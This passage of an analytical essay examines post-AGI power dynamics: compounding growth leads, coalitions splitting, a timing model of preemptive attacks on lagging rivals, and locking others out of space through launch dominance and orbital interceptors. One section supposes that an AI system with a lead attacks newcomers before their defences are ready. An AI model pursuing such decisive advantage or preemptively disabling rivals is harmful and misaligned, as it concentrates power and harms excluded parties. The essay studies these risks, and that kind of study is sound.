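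The comparison has limits. Neither Spain nor Portugal got its share by making an irrevocable threat against the other, so the treaty is weak evidence about whether such threats work. They also couldn't watch every ocean, whereas AI systems might be able to watch every launch site. Their rivals already had ships and guns and needed only to copy some methods of navigation. And three centuries is long for an empire but very short compared with how long a division of star systems might last.

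### Keeping newcomers out

All of this assumes that C gets the chance to grow strong. A and B may use their lead to prevent that, or A may use its own lead against everyone.

One way to overturn the division is to outgrow the other parties. Forethought's essay on whether one country could do this argues that, after AGI, countries could turn output into more AI workers and robots, which produce more output. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that A grows at 10% a period when it has 80 units and B at 2.5% when it has 20. After eight periods, A has 400 units and B has 25. A's share has risen from 80% to 94%, whereas it fell in the earlier example, where B grew faster.

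According to the essay, trade could prevent this. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a leader would need more than half of the world economy to leave all the others behind. The United States has about a quarter. If AI increased its share the way the Industrial Revolution increased Britain's, it would have about 70%. A leader that stopped trading would lose output, because no country makes everything it needs, but it might accept a temporary loss if it expected to dominate afterwards.

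Forethought is fairly convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and much of the new machinery would be built in other countries, where the workers and factories already are. The leader could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

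A LessWrong commenter on that essay expects copying to become much harder once AI systems do the research, because human spies could not join them and human employees would not know the secrets. The commenter concludes that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

An alliance that succeeded might not stay together. If each of 100 people controls an equal part of the economy, 51 of them can leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this may not want to form an alliance at all. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold such a group together, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

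An AI system with a lead could also attack newcomers before they are ready. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, how long the follower needs to prepare a defence, and how far the follower lags behind. The leader wins if

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If B is 15 days behind A, its defence is ready on day 18, before A can attack on day 30, and B survives. If C is 60 days behind, its defence isn't ready until day 63, and A can disable it first. The same technology can therefore leave A and B as established powers and keep everyone else out. MacAskill of Forethought expects one country or coalition to become far more powerful than all others, because even a small lead could soon become decisive during an intelligence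 explosion.

Space may offer the best chance to make such a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60% of the world economy might get only 60% of the rest, or it might take nearly everything by arriving first. Forethought's 2025 essay doesn't settle which is more likely. But even with proportional shares, a country that claimed 90% of the solar system during a temporary lead could keep those resources after others had caught up in technology.

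The United States already has a large lead in access to space. A Forethought podcast episode, summarised in its *ForeWord* (2026), discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock rivals out. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* judged it unlikely, but not impossible, that China would overtake the United States in total annual launches.

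More launches don't by themselves stop anyone else from launching, but a weapon might. The planned American missile defence system, Golden Dome, is meant to include large numbers of interceptors in orbit that can hit missiles while their engines are still burning. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to a 1961 programme and notes that it closely resembles Brilliant Pebbles, a concept from about 35 years ago. Interceptors that could hit a missile during launch could presumably also shoot down a rival's rocket on its way to orbit.

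Early arrivals may also shape the rules. The Belfer Center's *New Space Race* notes that reaching places such as the Moon's south pole first can bring influence over who may use them later. But rivals don't have to accept those rules, just as France didn't accept the line of 1494. The Space Review reports that China and Russia have declined to sign the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles promoted by the United States, and are building their own lunar framework.

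A party that expects others to lock it out has reason to fight before they finish. When C was weak, it kept the peace because it had 15 units and a war was worth 5 to it. If it foresees that exclusion will leave it with 1, it does better to fight at once. To prevent this, A and B would have to leave it at least 5 units or complete the exclusion before it could react. Forethought's podcast discusses how rivals might respond to an attempt to close off space, such as by jamming or hacking satellites, using lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. Avi Parrack, one of the speakers, expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but refrain from using it.
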